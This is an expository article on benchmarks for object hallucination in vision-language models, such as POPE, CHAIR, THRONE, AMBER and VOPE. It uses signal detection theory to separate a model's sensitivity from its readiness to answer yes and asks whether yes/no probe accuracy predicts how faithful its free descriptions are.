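# Does a model's skill at checking claims predict how faithful its own outputs are?

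## Yes/no questions and free descriptions as tests of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), one such model described a photograph of a living room in detail. It wrote that the room "features a dining table" and that a potted plant stood on the floor, but neither was there. When the researchers then asked it about the same photograph, "Is there a dining table in the image?", it answered "No", and it also denied that there was a plant.

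Researchers call the table a hallucination, meaning a statement in the output that the input does not support. Faithfulness is the degree to which the input, here the image, supports what a model states. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, which concerns knowledge of the world. Mistaking apples for peaches in an image is an error of faithfulness, while mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids is an error of factuality. Errors of faithfulness can concern an object, an attribute such as colour, or a relation between objects. Most tests cover only objects, which are the easiest to check.

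People mostly use these models to write free text, but tests often use yes/no questions because a program can check the answers against labels without interpreting prose. The living-room case shows that a model's yes/no answer and its free description can disagree about the same object in the same picture.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design, in which a network connects a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the connecting network converts into a form the language model can process alongside words. In LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a baseline, this network has only two layers. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice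 depends on the image, the prompt and everything it has written so far. A yes/no answer takes one token, so it depends only on the image and the prompt, while the eightieth word of a description also depends on the seventy-nine words the model wrote before it.

### Asking about named objects

The best-known yes/no test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of everyday object each picture contains. For each photograph the test asks six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The base rate, the share of tested claims that are true, is therefore one half. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

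- Random sampling picks any classes that the photograph lacks.
- Popular sampling picks the classes that are most frequent in the whole collection and missing from this photograph.
- Adversarial sampling picks the missing classes that most often appear together with what the photograph does contain.

In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) give two examples of adversarial questions, one about skis for a snowboarding scene and one about a refrigerator for a kitchen that has none in view. Each of the three sets has 3,000 questions. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that all three share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, so a model's scores can differ between sets only because of the absent objects. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 89.3 on the random set and 78.5 on the adversarial one. This fits their earlier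 finding that roughly half of all hallucinated objects in captions belonged to the ten most common COCO classes.

The score in question is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of present objects that the model affirms):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that answers "yes" to every question tells us nothing about the images, yet it gets a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, did this on the popular and adversarial sets of POPE. POPE therefore also reports the share of "yes" answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats high precision together with a balanced "yes" rate as the sign of a model that neither invents objects nor answers "no" to be safe.

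Wrong labels and misread answers can both distort the test's scores. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled its pictures by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 on average F1 dropped to tenth. Answers can be misread because a language model's vocabulary holds several versions of "yes" and "no", with and without a capital or a leading space, and some code decides the answer by comparing the model's scores for just two of them. Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5 never produced either of those two in 9,000 questions. Scoring by them lowered its adversarial F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's behaviour stayed the same. Five of the six papers they surveyed claim improvements on the adversarial set that are smaller than that gap, and none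 states how it read the answers, so it is unclear whether the problem affects them.

POPE is also getting too easy. In *To See or To Please* (2026), seven of nine recent models exceeded 85% accuracy, and the top six were less than three F1 points apart. Differences that small limit how well POPE scores can predict results on other tests.

### Counting errors in free text

Scoring descriptions is the older practice. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) for the one-sentence captions of the time. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes. "Player" counts as a person; a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then checks the classes it has found against those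 in the image and computes two rates:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all captions}\}|}$$

One captioning system described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image showed no bench. One of the three objects the caption names is false, so its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is one third, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated in CHAIR<sub>s</sub>. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

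CHAIR combines COCO's object labels with human-written captions of the same picture to decide what an image contains. Rohrbach and colleagues justify this with the example of "dining table". COCO's annotators labeled only actual dining tables, but people writing captions also call coffee tables and side tables "tables", so a metric that used only the labels would count it as an error when a model did the same. However, if someone's caption for a living room mentions the coffee table, CHAIR may well accept a dining table that the model made up.

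Li and colleagues preferred polling because CHAIR's rates changed with the wording of the prompt. They gave five models two instructions with nearly the same meaning, one to generate a short caption and one to provide a brief description. With the second wording, the captions of LLaVA (the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5) grew about 40% longer, its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and it fell behind MultiModal-GPT, which it had beaten with the first. Across four wordings of each test, the standard deviation of LLaVA's scores was 0.78 points on POPE and 3.22 on CHAIR<sub>i</sub>. CHAIR also needs hand-written parsing rules, which can misparse the style of newer models.

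That comparison makes POPE look better than it should. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every set. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 66.7, so LLaVA's F1 could hardly change with the wording, and its four scores ranged from 66.67 to 68.65. And if a longer description does contain more false objects, its higher CHAIR score is correct. Li and colleagues also argued that objects whose presence a model denies seldom appear in its captions. This held for the two models they checked, though *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports denials in about one case in ten.

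CHAIR has faults that matter more as descriptions get longer. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) list several in *THRONE*. The metric ignores what a description leaves out, so a model could name one real object in the entire test, write "A natural scene" for every other picture, and get a perfect score of zero false objects out of one. Matching by words also causes errors. "Seat" is listed as a synonym for "chair", so a toilet seat counts as a chair, and a passing remark about the customers a market might attract counts as a claim that there are people in the picture.

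Kaul and colleagues' own test, THRONE, replaces the word list with language models that read the text. The vision-language model receives the same neutral prompt, "Describe this image in detail.", for each of 5,000 COCO photographs. A separate language model reads each description, without seeing the image, and answers whether it implies that an object from each of 80 classes is present, which makes 400,000 judgements. Because a single language model can make mistakes, Kaul and colleagues use three of different sizes and three wordings of the question, and they accept a judgement only when all nine answers agree. For most of the vision-language models they tested, they discard fewer than 4% of the judgements under this rule.

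From the accepted verdicts they compute precision and recall for each class and average over classes. Precision is here the share of mentioned objects that are really in the image, one minus the quantity that CHAIR<sub>i</sub> measures. Recall is the share of present objects that the description mentions, so terse answers no longer win. The main score is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

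$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Kaul and colleagues then checked 165 descriptions by hand. CHAIR and THRONE agreed on about 70% of all descriptions, and where they agreed, they were wrong in only 2.5% of judgements. Where they disagreed, CHAIR was wrong in 23.3% and THRONE in 8.0%. That works out to an overall error rate of roughly 9% for CHAIR and 4% for THRONE. Many of THRONE's remaining errors come from COCO's odd definitions, such as including computer monitors in the "tv" class. The sample is small for such exact figures, but the gap between the two error rates is wide where the methods disagree.

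THRONE covers every class, whereas POPE's three sets together cover at most 12 of the 80 classes for any photograph and limit absent objects to a fixed quota. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 classes for every image, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%. Most classes are absent from most pictures, so asking about all of them gives the model far more chances to say "yes" wrongly. Kaul and colleagues also found that models' ranks on POPE and on THRONE agree only loosely.

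AMBER puts both kinds of test on one set of pictures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, gathered 1,004 images that they had reason to think no model had trained on, and annotated each for objects, attributes and contact between objects. They also listed absent objects that a model might be tempted to imagine. The captioning half uses the prompt "Describe this image." Let $N$ be the annotated kinds of object that a description names, $A$ the objects actually present and $H$ the tempting absent ones. Then, for each description:

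$$\mathrm{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|N \cap A|}{|N|} \qquad \mathrm{Cover} = \frac{|N \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \mathrm{Cog} = \frac{|N \cap H|}{|N|}$$

A fourth measure, Hal, is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. Cover measures recall, and Cog measures how much a model is misled by associations that people also make easily.

The yes/no half asks whether the tempting objects are there, whether a present object has a certain state, number or action, and whether two objects touch. Precision and recall here refer to questions whose right answer is "no". A high recall on AMBER therefore means that a model rejects false claims, while on POPE it means that the model accepts true ones, and anyone comparing the two columns in a results table has to keep that in mind. An overall figure joins the halves:

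$$\text{AMBER Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{CHAIR} + F_1)$$

Averaging like this can hide a difference between how well a model answers yes/no questions and how faithfully it describes images. LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, another 2023 model, had average scores of 83.5 and 83.4. LLaVA-1.5 did better on the yes/no questions (an F1 of 74.7 against 72.3), but 36.4% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 23.6% for CogVLM.

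These tests remain standard despite their faults. *VIGOR* (November 2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucination in a newer type of model, reports results on POPE, CHAIR and AMBER. *SDCD* (Xia, Wang and Li, 2026) uses POPE and CHAIR, and for CHAIR it prompts models for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images.

### Objects named on purpose

All these ways of scoring a description assume that a model which names an object means to assert that it is there. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, object that this is often untrue. A model that speculates about what happened just before a photograph was taken may mention a toy that nobody can see, and a story about a picture ought to contain things that are not in it. Their test has the model write something, extracts the objects it named and asks the model whether each one is in the image. Every object then falls into one of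 four groups:

| | In the image | Not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model affirms it when asked | true description ($D_T$) | hallucination ($D_H$) |
| Model denies it when asked | hallucination ($I_H$) | true imagination ($I_T$) |

Two error rates follow, one for what the model presents as fact and one for what it disowns, along with a measure of how much it disowns in all:

$$\text{Hal-D} = \frac{|D_H|}{|D_T|+|D_H|} \qquad \text{Hal-I} = \frac{|I_H|}{|I_T|+|I_H|} \qquad \text{Exp} = \frac{|I_T|+|I_H|}{|D_T|+|D_H|+|I_T|+|I_H|}$$

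In these terms, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is $(|D_H|+|I_T|)$ divided by all objects named, so it counts an invented object as an error even when the model acknowledges that the object is not in the image. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> and Hal-D give similar results for plain captions, but in story writing CHAIR<sub>i</sub> made strong models look far worse than they were. GPT-4o, for example, said that 33% of the objects it had named in stories were not in the image, compared with 5.4% in captions.

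VOPE's rule fits stories better than descriptions. The living-room model named a dining table and then denied it was there, which VOPE would classify as true imagination. Han and colleagues treat the same pattern as a sign of hallucination, and they are surely right about this caption, because the model was prompted for a description and presented the table as fact. A denial shows only that the model can reject the claim when asked. To tell whether it was merely imagining the object when it wrote the sentence, one has to look at the task and the surrounding wording.

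### What it would mean to predict

Whether yes/no answers "predict" faithfulness can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

Model-level prediction matters when choosing between models. Someone who ranks a dozen models by POPE score wants to know whether those near the top also hallucinate less in their descriptions. The natural test is to correlate the models' scores on yes/no questions with their scores for free descriptions, such as those from THRONE.

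Claim-level prediction uses one model's output and doesn't depend on how that model ranks against others. After the model writes a description, someone turns each claim in it into a question, and the model answers. The prediction succeeds if the model tends to answer "yes" for the true claims and "no" for the false ones, as it did for the dining table.

The last meaning concerns whether training that improves a model's yes/no answers also improves its descriptions, or vice versa. Han and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 check its own descriptions with yes/no questions and trained it to prefer those with fewer contradictions. On AMBER, its F1 on yes/no questions rose from 74.7 to 85.2, and the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. But because the model was trained on descriptions, with the yes/no answers as a guide, these results don't show what training on yes/no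 questions alone would do. Kaul and colleagues changed LLaVA-1.5's training in another way, and its descriptions improved greatly while its yes/no answers on POPE hardly improved.

Claim-level prediction can succeed where prediction across models fails. Suppose two models each answer "no" when asked about any false object in their own descriptions. Claim-level prediction is then perfect for both, but the model with the lower POPE score may still write more faithful descriptions, perhaps because it mentions only what is obvious.

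There are three views on whether a model's answers to yes/no questions predict how faithful its descriptions are. Han and colleagues hold that a short question reveals what the model has taken from the image, so its answers show which of its own statements are faithful. A second view is that recognising a named object and producing a description are separate abilities, so skill at one is a poor guide to skill at the other. Others expect a model to repeat its mistakes when it checks them, because whatever led it to describe a table that isn't in the image, for example, will also lead it to answer "yes" when asked whether there is one.

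## Separating sensitivity from readiness to say yes

A model may wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether a picture contains a dining table for two reasons. The picture may have given it as much evidence of a table as a picture that contains one, or the evidence may have been weak and the model tends to answer "yes" even then. The difference matters for all three views, because a bias towards "yes" can be mistaken for an inability to see what is in the picture, or for an error that the model repeats when it checks its own work.

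Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, measures sensitivity and readiness to say yes separately. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells true claims from false ones, regardless of any tendency to favor yes or no. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before it says yes.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines someone on a foggy night trying to judge whether a person is coming down the street. The observer combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and perhaps perfume into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies with the fog and the observer's own nervous system, so an empty street sometimes gives more evidence of a person than an occupied one. In a yes/no probe, the question is whether an object is in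 the image, and much of the variation comes from the photographs. For example, a kitchen without a refrigerator may give more evidence of one if it has a tall white cupboard.

The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread whether the object is absent or present. If we measure evidence in standard deviations and put zero halfway between the two means, the mean is $-d'/2$ for absent objects and $+d'/2$ for present ones, where the sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the means. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold $c$, called the criterion. A threshold of zero favours neither answer, and a negative one favours "yes".

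Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point $t$ standard deviations above its mean. The hit rate $H$ (the share of true claims that the observer accepts) and the false-alarm rate $FA$ (the share of false claims that it accepts) are then

$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

The function $z$ reverses $\Phi$, turning a share back into a number of standard deviations: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1, $z(0.16)$ about −1 and $z(0.98)$ about 2. If we apply it to both equations, then subtract one from the other for $d'$ and average them for $c$, we get

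$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

An observer that accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. One that accepts 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones has nearly the same $d'$, but its $c$ is about −1.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies both measures to vision-language models deciding whether two photographs show the same individual animal. It lists the accuracy for each level of $d'$ on balanced questions as 69% for a $d'$ of 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3. The formulas give no finite value when a model gives the same answer every time, because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

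A threshold away from zero need not be a fault. Landy derives the best threshold from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the object is present divided by its probability if the object is absent. The observer gains most by answering "yes" when this ratio exceeds

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})} \times \frac{V(\text{correct "no"}) - V(\text{false alarm})}{V(\text{hit}) - V(\text{miss})}$$

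where $V$ is the value of each outcome. Airport baggage screeners get conflicting advice from this formula: weapons are rare, which calls for a high threshold, but missing one can be a disaster, which calls for a low one. With equal spreads the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply $d'$ times the evidence, so the best criterion is $c = \ln\beta / d'$. On a balanced test such as POPE, $\beta$ is 1 if both kinds of error cost the same, and the best criterion is then zero.

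### Equal accuracy, different observers

Accuracy mixes the two quantities. Each of these three invented observers gets 75% of a balanced test right:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Ready to say "yes" | 95% | 45% | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| Reluctant to say "yes" | 55% | 5% | 1.77 | +0.76 |

The neutral observer is the worst at telling true claims from false ones, and it matches the others' accuracy only because its threshold suits the test. If either of the others moved its threshold to zero, its accuracy would rise to about 81%.

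Real models differ in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark on when a model should call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it for most examples, including many that did not need it. In a yes/no test on videos in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B scored 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. Both had a $d'$ of 0.51, but Qwen's criterion was +0.08 and Gemini's was −0.70. Gemini accepted 83% of the true claims and also 67% of the false ones. Because the two models were equally sensitive, Qwen's slightly higher accuracy is not evidence that it saw more in the videos.

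### ROC curves and unequal variance

As an observer with fixed sensitivity lowers its threshold, its hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise from 0 to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The criterion sets the observer's point on the curve, and $d'$ sets how far the curve bends away from the diagonal, where an observer accepts true and false claims equally often. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gives more evidence than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC does not assume normal distributions. It is 0.5 for an observer that can't tell true claims from false ones and 1 for a perfect observer.

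Drawing a curve takes more than one pair of rates. Researchers get the other points by measuring graded confidence, such as the probability a language model assigns to its answer, or by getting the observer to change its threshold. A benchmark that records only "yes" or "no" gives a single point, which many different curves can pass through.

This matters when the two distributions have different spreads. If we plot $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$, the curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for false claims divided by that for true claims. Equal spreads give a slope of 1, and then $d'$ is the same everywhere on the line. Otherwise it changes with the threshold. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the means lie two standard deviations of the false claims apart. At a false-alarm rate of 50% the usual formula gives a $d'$ of 1.2, and at 2.3% it gives 2.0, although only the threshold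 has moved. A version of the measure that allows for the slope $s$ avoids this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[z(H) - s\,z(FA)]$$

It requires knowing $s$, and a single hit rate and false-alarm rate can't supply it.

### Precision and the base rate

Hit and false-alarm rates describe what an observer does with true claims and with false ones, so they do not depend on how many of each the test contains. Precision does. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

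$$P = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)\,FA}$$

The observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a precision of 84% on a balanced test. If someone asks it about all 80 COCO classes for a photograph that contains four of them, its precision falls to 22%, because 19 classes are absent for every one that is present.

LLaVA-1.5's loss of precision when Kaul and colleagues asked it about every class was a drop of this kind. The precision of an earlier version, LLaVA-v1.3, fell much further, from 58.0% on POPE to 7.7%, while its hit rate barely changed (98.4% and 99.2%). The tests differ in more than base rate, because many of the absent objects in POPE are chosen to be ones a model is likely to think are present. That should cause more false alarms on POPE, yet precision was still about seven times higher there.

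The effect runs the other way when a model checks its own descriptions, because most of what it writes is true. About 80% of the objects that LLaVA-v1.3 mentioned in THRONE were in the image. Suppose the same 84%/16% observer checks 100 claims like these. It accepts about 67 of the 80 true ones and 3 of the 20 false ones, so 96% of its "yes" answers are right. It rejects 17 false claims and 13 true ones, so only 57% of its "no" answers are right. A checker that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time. High agreement between a model's descriptions and its checks can therefore come from the base rate alone, and a study has to report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately to rule this out.

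### One model before and after retraining

Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-v1.3 to list the objects in an image before responding. Each training example began with a list of objects in the image and their rough positions, followed by six objects marked "absent", which the researchers chose mostly from objects that often appear with those present. The retrained model also listed objects before answering in testing. The researchers trained one version on COCO's object labels and another on those plus labels from Visual Genome, a second image collection.

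The paper gives precision, recall and F1 on POPE. Recall is the hit rate, and on balanced questions the formula for precision rearranges to

$$FA = \frac{H(1-P)}{P}$$

The last three columns of this table are a calculation from the published figures. They do not appear in the paper.

| LLaVA-v1.3 | Precision | Hit rate | F1 | $FA$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 98.4% | 73.0 | 71% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
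| Retrained, COCO labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 80.0 | 32% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Retrained, both sets of labels | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.8 | 17% | 1.9 | 0.0 |

With COCO labels, F1 rose by seven points, and nearly all of the gain came from a stricter criterion for answering "yes". Changing only the criterion would have taken F1 to 79.3, while the tiny rise in $d'$ alone would have taken it to 73.3. The original criterion would have suited a test in which about nine in ten of the objects were present, but on POPE only half are. Practice at marking objects "absent" is a plausible cause of the change, though the listing step at test time may have contributed. The version with both sets of labels did become somewhat more sensitive.

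This calculation has two weak points. First, it assumes equal spreads, which nobody has checked for this model. With a slope of 0.6, the same figures would mean that sensitivity fell, from a $d_a$ of 2.2 to 1.8, so the improvement would still come from the criterion. Second, the hit rate of 98.4% is so close to the ceiling that one percentage point less would lower $z(H)$ by 0.2. Wrong "yes" labels are common enough in POPE to make an error of that size likely. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) has an extreme form of this problem. When every hit rate has the same value near the ceiling, $d'$ and $c$ both depend only on the false-alarm rate, so the data cannot separate them. In the calculation above, by contrast, the hit rate fell by ten points, as a stricter criterion predicts.

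Averaged over classes, the precision of the model's free descriptions rose from 79.9% to 83.2% with COCO labels, and their recall rose from 65.3% to 68.8%. If the model had only become more reluctant to mention objects, precision would have risen and recall would have fallen. Whatever improved the descriptions barely changed the sensitivity of the yes/no answers, and the large gain in yes/no F1 came mostly from a change in the threshold for saying yes.

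### Whether the theory fits language models

Calculations like this are useful only if $d'$ and $c$ behave in language models roughly as the theory predicts. Its central prediction is that anything that changes only an observer's willingness to say yes should change $c$ but not $d'$. The most direct tests so far use only text.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open language models whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and Laubrock tested each one before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI, and others stated 80%. A model that uses the stated figure should answer "AI" more readily when it is 80%, but the figure can't help the model tell the texts apart.

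Laubrock made 72 comparisons between the two prompts. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of them, and did so reliably in 42. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, so its criterion could not shift. Averaged over all 72, the criterion $c$ changed by 1.19 and sensitivity $d'$ by 0.14, with no consistent direction for $d'$. The clearest cases are the 14 in which the model's answers varied under both prompts. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and sensitivity in only three. Changing the order in which the prompt named the two answers also affected mainly the criterion, which changed by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.16 for $d'$. One model, OLMo 2, called 89% of the short chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other.

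The theory holds approximately, but a shift of 0.14 in $d'$ is not negligible when researchers report improvements of a similar size, and the change was statistically significant in 28 of the 72 comparisons. Laubrock concludes that a criterion is a property of a model and its prompt together, so he compares versions only on identical prompts.

The models also adjusted to the stated share by the wrong amount. By Landy's formula, raising the share from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of every answer by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. The raw models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift varied with the wording of the sentence. A model that is told how common false claims are will probably adjust in the right direction, but these results give little reason to expect it to adjust by a sensible amount.

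Some results can't be explained by poor sensitivity or a bad criterion in the ordinary sense. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it leaned more strongly towards "AI" for texts by humans than for texts by an AI. Changing the criterion moves the answers to all texts in the same direction, so it can't reverse their order. Yet simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activations separated the same articles with a median $d'$ of 2.66. The models had the information, but their answers used it badly or backwards. A $d'$ calculated from answers to a short question measures how well those answers separate true from false claims, and it can miss information that the model has picked up from its input.

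Dong and colleagues instead tried to move the criterion. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. The humidifier would be the wrong choice in a dangerously wet room, so a model can't answer from knowledge of the tool alone. A rule gives each question an evidence score based on how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, and the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes" at zero. The slope of a model's "yes" rate against this score measures its sensitivity, and the score at which the fitted rate crosses one half measures its criterion.

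Across 44 open models, sensitivity behaved like an ability. It generally rose with size within a model family, and its ranking matched $d'$ on three of four outside benchmarks. The criterion behaved more like a setting, since it was +2.18 in one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and −1.10 in another release of the same model.

Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by adding a fixed direction to a model's activations that pushed it towards "yes", then training an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model. In Qwen3-8B this moved the crossing point from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope went from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the error. None of the four models they treated this way showed a significant change in sensitivity, although for two the data were too noisy to rule one out. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B on correct answers more than doubled its slope and brought its crossing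 point close to zero. A retrained model that scores better on yes/no questions may therefore have gained sensitivity, changed its criterion or both, and finding out which requires measuring the two separately.

The shift carried over to six other benchmarks. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to say yes, and mostly fell or stayed level where it had been too ready to. But a model's crossing point on the tool questions did not consistently predict its $c$ elsewhere, with correlations near zero on three of four benchmarks. It would therefore be risky to assume that a model's leaning on POPE holds for other kinds of questions.

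The evidence scale fits the models less well. Their "yes" rates jumped once, just below the boundary, and were flat on either side of the jump, so a tool that helped a lot got no more "yes" answers than one that helped a little. A simple step function predicted the answers as well as the smooth curve did. The theory concerns evidence inside the observer, so these results don't refute it, but they show that a score computed from outside can be a poor measure of that evidence.

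### When temperature moves both numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that changing a model's temperature is not a pure change of criterion, although it looks like one. Temperature controls how often a model picks words other than the most probable. Cacioli had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, and the AUC measured how well this evidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Before collecting the data, Cacioli predicted that temperature would move the criterion and leave the AUC unchanged.

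Between the lowest and highest temperature, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the criterion rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4. The AUC rose because a higher temperature spreads out the log-probabilities, which separates right answers from wrong ones better even as the answers get worse. The raw version of Llama-3-8B, for example, got 59.2% of one set of questions right at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

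The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, all below 1, which means that evidence also varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. A slope of about 0.8 is typical in human recognition memory. The raw model was close to that, and the two instruction-tuned models were further from it. If slopes like 0.6 are also common in vision-language models, a $d'$ calculated from a single pair of rates can change noticeably when only the threshold has changed.

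The criterion in this study is a point on each model's own scale of log-probabilities. No model answered yes or no, so the result bears less directly on yes/no probes than Laubrock's does. The models were also small, and in a check by hand, the scoring program had marked 30.1% of right answers as wrong. Still, one comparison resembles the LLaVA calculation. On one question set, at the standard temperature, the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B differed by only 0.06 in sensitivity but by 0.48 in criterion.

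### Which way models lean

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. A similar tendency in models would raise both hits and false alarms on yes/no probes, and LLaVA, which answered "yes" to nearly every question on POPE, looked acquiescent. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) studies this tendency in LLaVA-1.5 using paired questions, where a small change to the image or the wording flips the right answer. It measures the tendency as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions for which "yes" is right.

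In text, the published finding is the opposite. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concludes that models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun gave five models questions about legal documents. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, models answered "no" to the plain yes/no version 31% to 203% more often than they chose the matching option in the neutral version. Braun reports that "no" also became more common in four of the five models when they were asked whether they disagreed. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

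Braun's conclusion about the word "no" depends on a doubtful comparison. A "no" to "Do you disagree?" means that the clause is valid, but the percentages compare these answers with how often models chose "void" in the neutral version. A better check combines the two opposite wordings. A consistent model that answers "yes" to "Do you agree?" answers "no" to "Do you disagree?", so exactly half its answers across both wordings should be "yes". Calculated from Braun's published English counts, the share of "yes" was 60% to 65% for four models and 49% for GPT-4o. On this reading, four of the five lean towards "yes", as people do. In English, the models rejected the suggested answer more often under every wording than in the neutral version. This may be partly because the neutral version always named the suggested answer first.

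Dong and colleagues used reversed wordings for the same purpose, asking models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. A model that is reluctant to act tends to answer "yes" to this question, while a model that prefers the word "No" tends to answer "no" under either wording. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance was almost entirely a preference for "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after correction for that preference.

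The direction of the bias varies. Early vision-language models leaned strongly towards "yes" about objects, while most of Dong and colleagues' models leaned towards "no" about actions, and wording can shift either bias. POPE has no questions about whether an object is missing, so its scores can't show whether a model has a low threshold for judging that an object is present or just favours the word "yes".

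### When the model writes the claims it judges

In a laboratory experiment, the observer's threshold for saying yes doesn't affect what the experimenter shows next. The same is true of POPE, because its designers choose which absent objects to ask about. But when a model checks its own description, it is judging claims it chose itself. In Cacioli's experiment, for example, changing the temperature was supposed to shift only the threshold, but it also changed the answers to be judged.

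The same formulas apply when a model checks its own answers, but the inputs are different. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) defines the hit rate for self-checks as the probability that a model says "yes" to its own answer when the answer is right, and the false-alarm rate as the probability that it says "yes" when the answer is wrong. Psychologists call this type 2 detection, to distinguish it from judgements about the outside world. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) similarly uses an ROC curve to show how well a model's confidence separates its own right and wrong answers. The same model can have very different $d'$ values on POPE and on self-checks, because the false claims differ.

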